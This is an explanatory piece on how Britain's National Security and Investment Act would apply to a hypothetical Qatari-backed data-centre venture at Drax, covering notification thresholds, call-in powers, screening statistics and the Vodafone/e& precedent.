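Britain's main legal check on such investments is the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. It applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. The government can impose conditions on an acquisition, block it, or unwind it after completion, as Hill Dickinson's *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act* explains.

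Buyers must notify the government of some deals involving companies that carry out specified activities in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, energy, defence and data infrastructure. A buyer needs approval before its share of the company's ownership or votes rises above 25 per cent, above 50 per cent, or to 75 per cent or more. It must also notify the government if its votes would let it pass or block company resolutions. Completing such a deal without approval is a criminal offence, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

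The government can also "call in" a deal that nobody had to notify for a full security assessment. This power covers smaller stakes that give a buyer material influence over a company, as well as purchases of assets, including land. The government can generally use it up to five years after an acquisition, but must act within six months of learning of the deal.

The government stops very few transactions. It received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It called in 4.4 per cent of those it reviewed and made nine final orders, eight of which let the deal go ahead with conditions. Data infrastructure was among the areas with the most final orders, and buyers linked to the United Arab Emirates were among those the government examined in detail. Gulf investors therefore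 have a fair chance of approval but are not exempt from review.

The government refused a parliamentary committee's request for faster treatment of accredited "allied" capital, according to Paul Weiss' *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors*. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary by Dan Spacie for the defence think tank, describes a system of "cases, not countries". Chinese buyers still attract disproportionate scrutiny, but 52 per cent of the deals called in during 2025–26 involved a buyer associated with Britain, compared with 30 per cent for China (a deal can count towards both).

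The government is also widening the rules for data centres. The data infrastructure category currently focuses on companies that handle data for public bodies. The revised category will cover every data centre that a third party operates, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), which sets out decisions made in March. Some respondents had asked for a minimum size, but the government refused because a small data centre can do critical work and one investor might build up a large share of the total by buying many small sites.

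These changes need secondary legislation, and the old rules apply until it takes effect, according to the UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*. Ministers planned to bring the legislation to Parliament before the end of 2026. In late September, Spacie still described the changes as subject to it.

### The Act applied to Drax

The rules suit buying an existing company better than building a new data centre. Suppose Qai and Brookfield set up a new British company, each take half the shares, and lease land from Drax.

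1. **The agreement of November 2026.** If no shares or land changed hands, nobody had to notify the government. It could still call in the deal, because the Act covers acquisitions that the parties are only contemplating.
2. **The new company.** Qai's half would be well above the 25 per cent threshold. But a company that has only just come into existence does not yet run a data centre, so the duty to notify would probably not apply.
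3. **The lease.** The company would gain the right to use land, which counts as an asset. Buyers do not have to notify purchases of assets, but the government can call them in. It might look at this one more closely than most, because the land is next to Britain's largest power station.
4. **The opening.** The company would now run a data centre of the kind the revised rules cover. Starting a business is not an acquisition, however, so opening the building would not require a notification either.
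5. **A later sale.** If Qai then raised its share from 50 to 60 per cent, or Brookfield sold its half to another fund, the buyer would have to notify and wait for approval under the revised rules.

Whether the deal must be notified to the government would depend on its structure. If the tenant ran the building entirely for its own use, the data centre might not count as third-party operated. If Drax put its generators into a shared company, the energy rules would matter too. The government is lowering the main capacity threshold in those rules from 1 GW to 500 MW, and Drax's station is far above both. Qai's share of the venture is undisclosed. At 25 per cent or less, Qai might avoid the duty to notify even after the data centre opened, though the government could still call in the deal if Qai had material influence.

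The partners might notify the government of the deal even if they do not have to. The government decides within 30 working days whether to call in a notified deal, and clearance would remove most of the risk that it intervenes later. Banks would value that because they do not want to finance a building whose owners might have to sell it quickly.

No review of the Drax project had been publicly reported by early December. This is weak evidence that none was under way, because the government publishes final orders but does not normally announce each deal it examines or clears. It may also be too early for a review, since the parties have yet to negotiate their main contracts.

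### The Vodafone precedent

The closest British precedent is the government's decision in January 2024 to impose conditions on the relationship between Vodafone and e&, a telecoms group controlled by the Emirati state. e& owned only 14.6 per cent of Vodafone, well below the threshold for compulsory notice, but the government decided that the stake and a strategic agreement between the companies together gave e& material influence. It let e& keep its shares but required Vodafone to set up a committee to oversee the company's work affecting national security.

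Qai's share of the Drax venture is likely to be larger than the 14.6 per cent stake in Vodafone, so Qai would have more influence, though over a much smaller business. Vodafone already ran networks that millions of people and parts of the government relied on, while the data centre at Drax has no customers. The government therefore has less to protect at Drax and would probably approve the investment, perhaps with limits on Qatari access to the machines and to customer information.

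Other cases suggest conditions could go further. RUSI reports that in 2025 the government required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience, a maker of scientific equipment, to keep manufacturing and supplying from Britain. A similar order at Drax might require the owners to keep some computing capacity available to British customers. The government would first have to show that the Qatari investment put this access at risk, which is hard because the capacity does not exist yet.

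The position would change if a government department became the tenant. That would give Drax its best claim to be providing sovereign computing. It would also make the data centre much more like Vodafone, with a foreign state owning part of a system the British government relied on.
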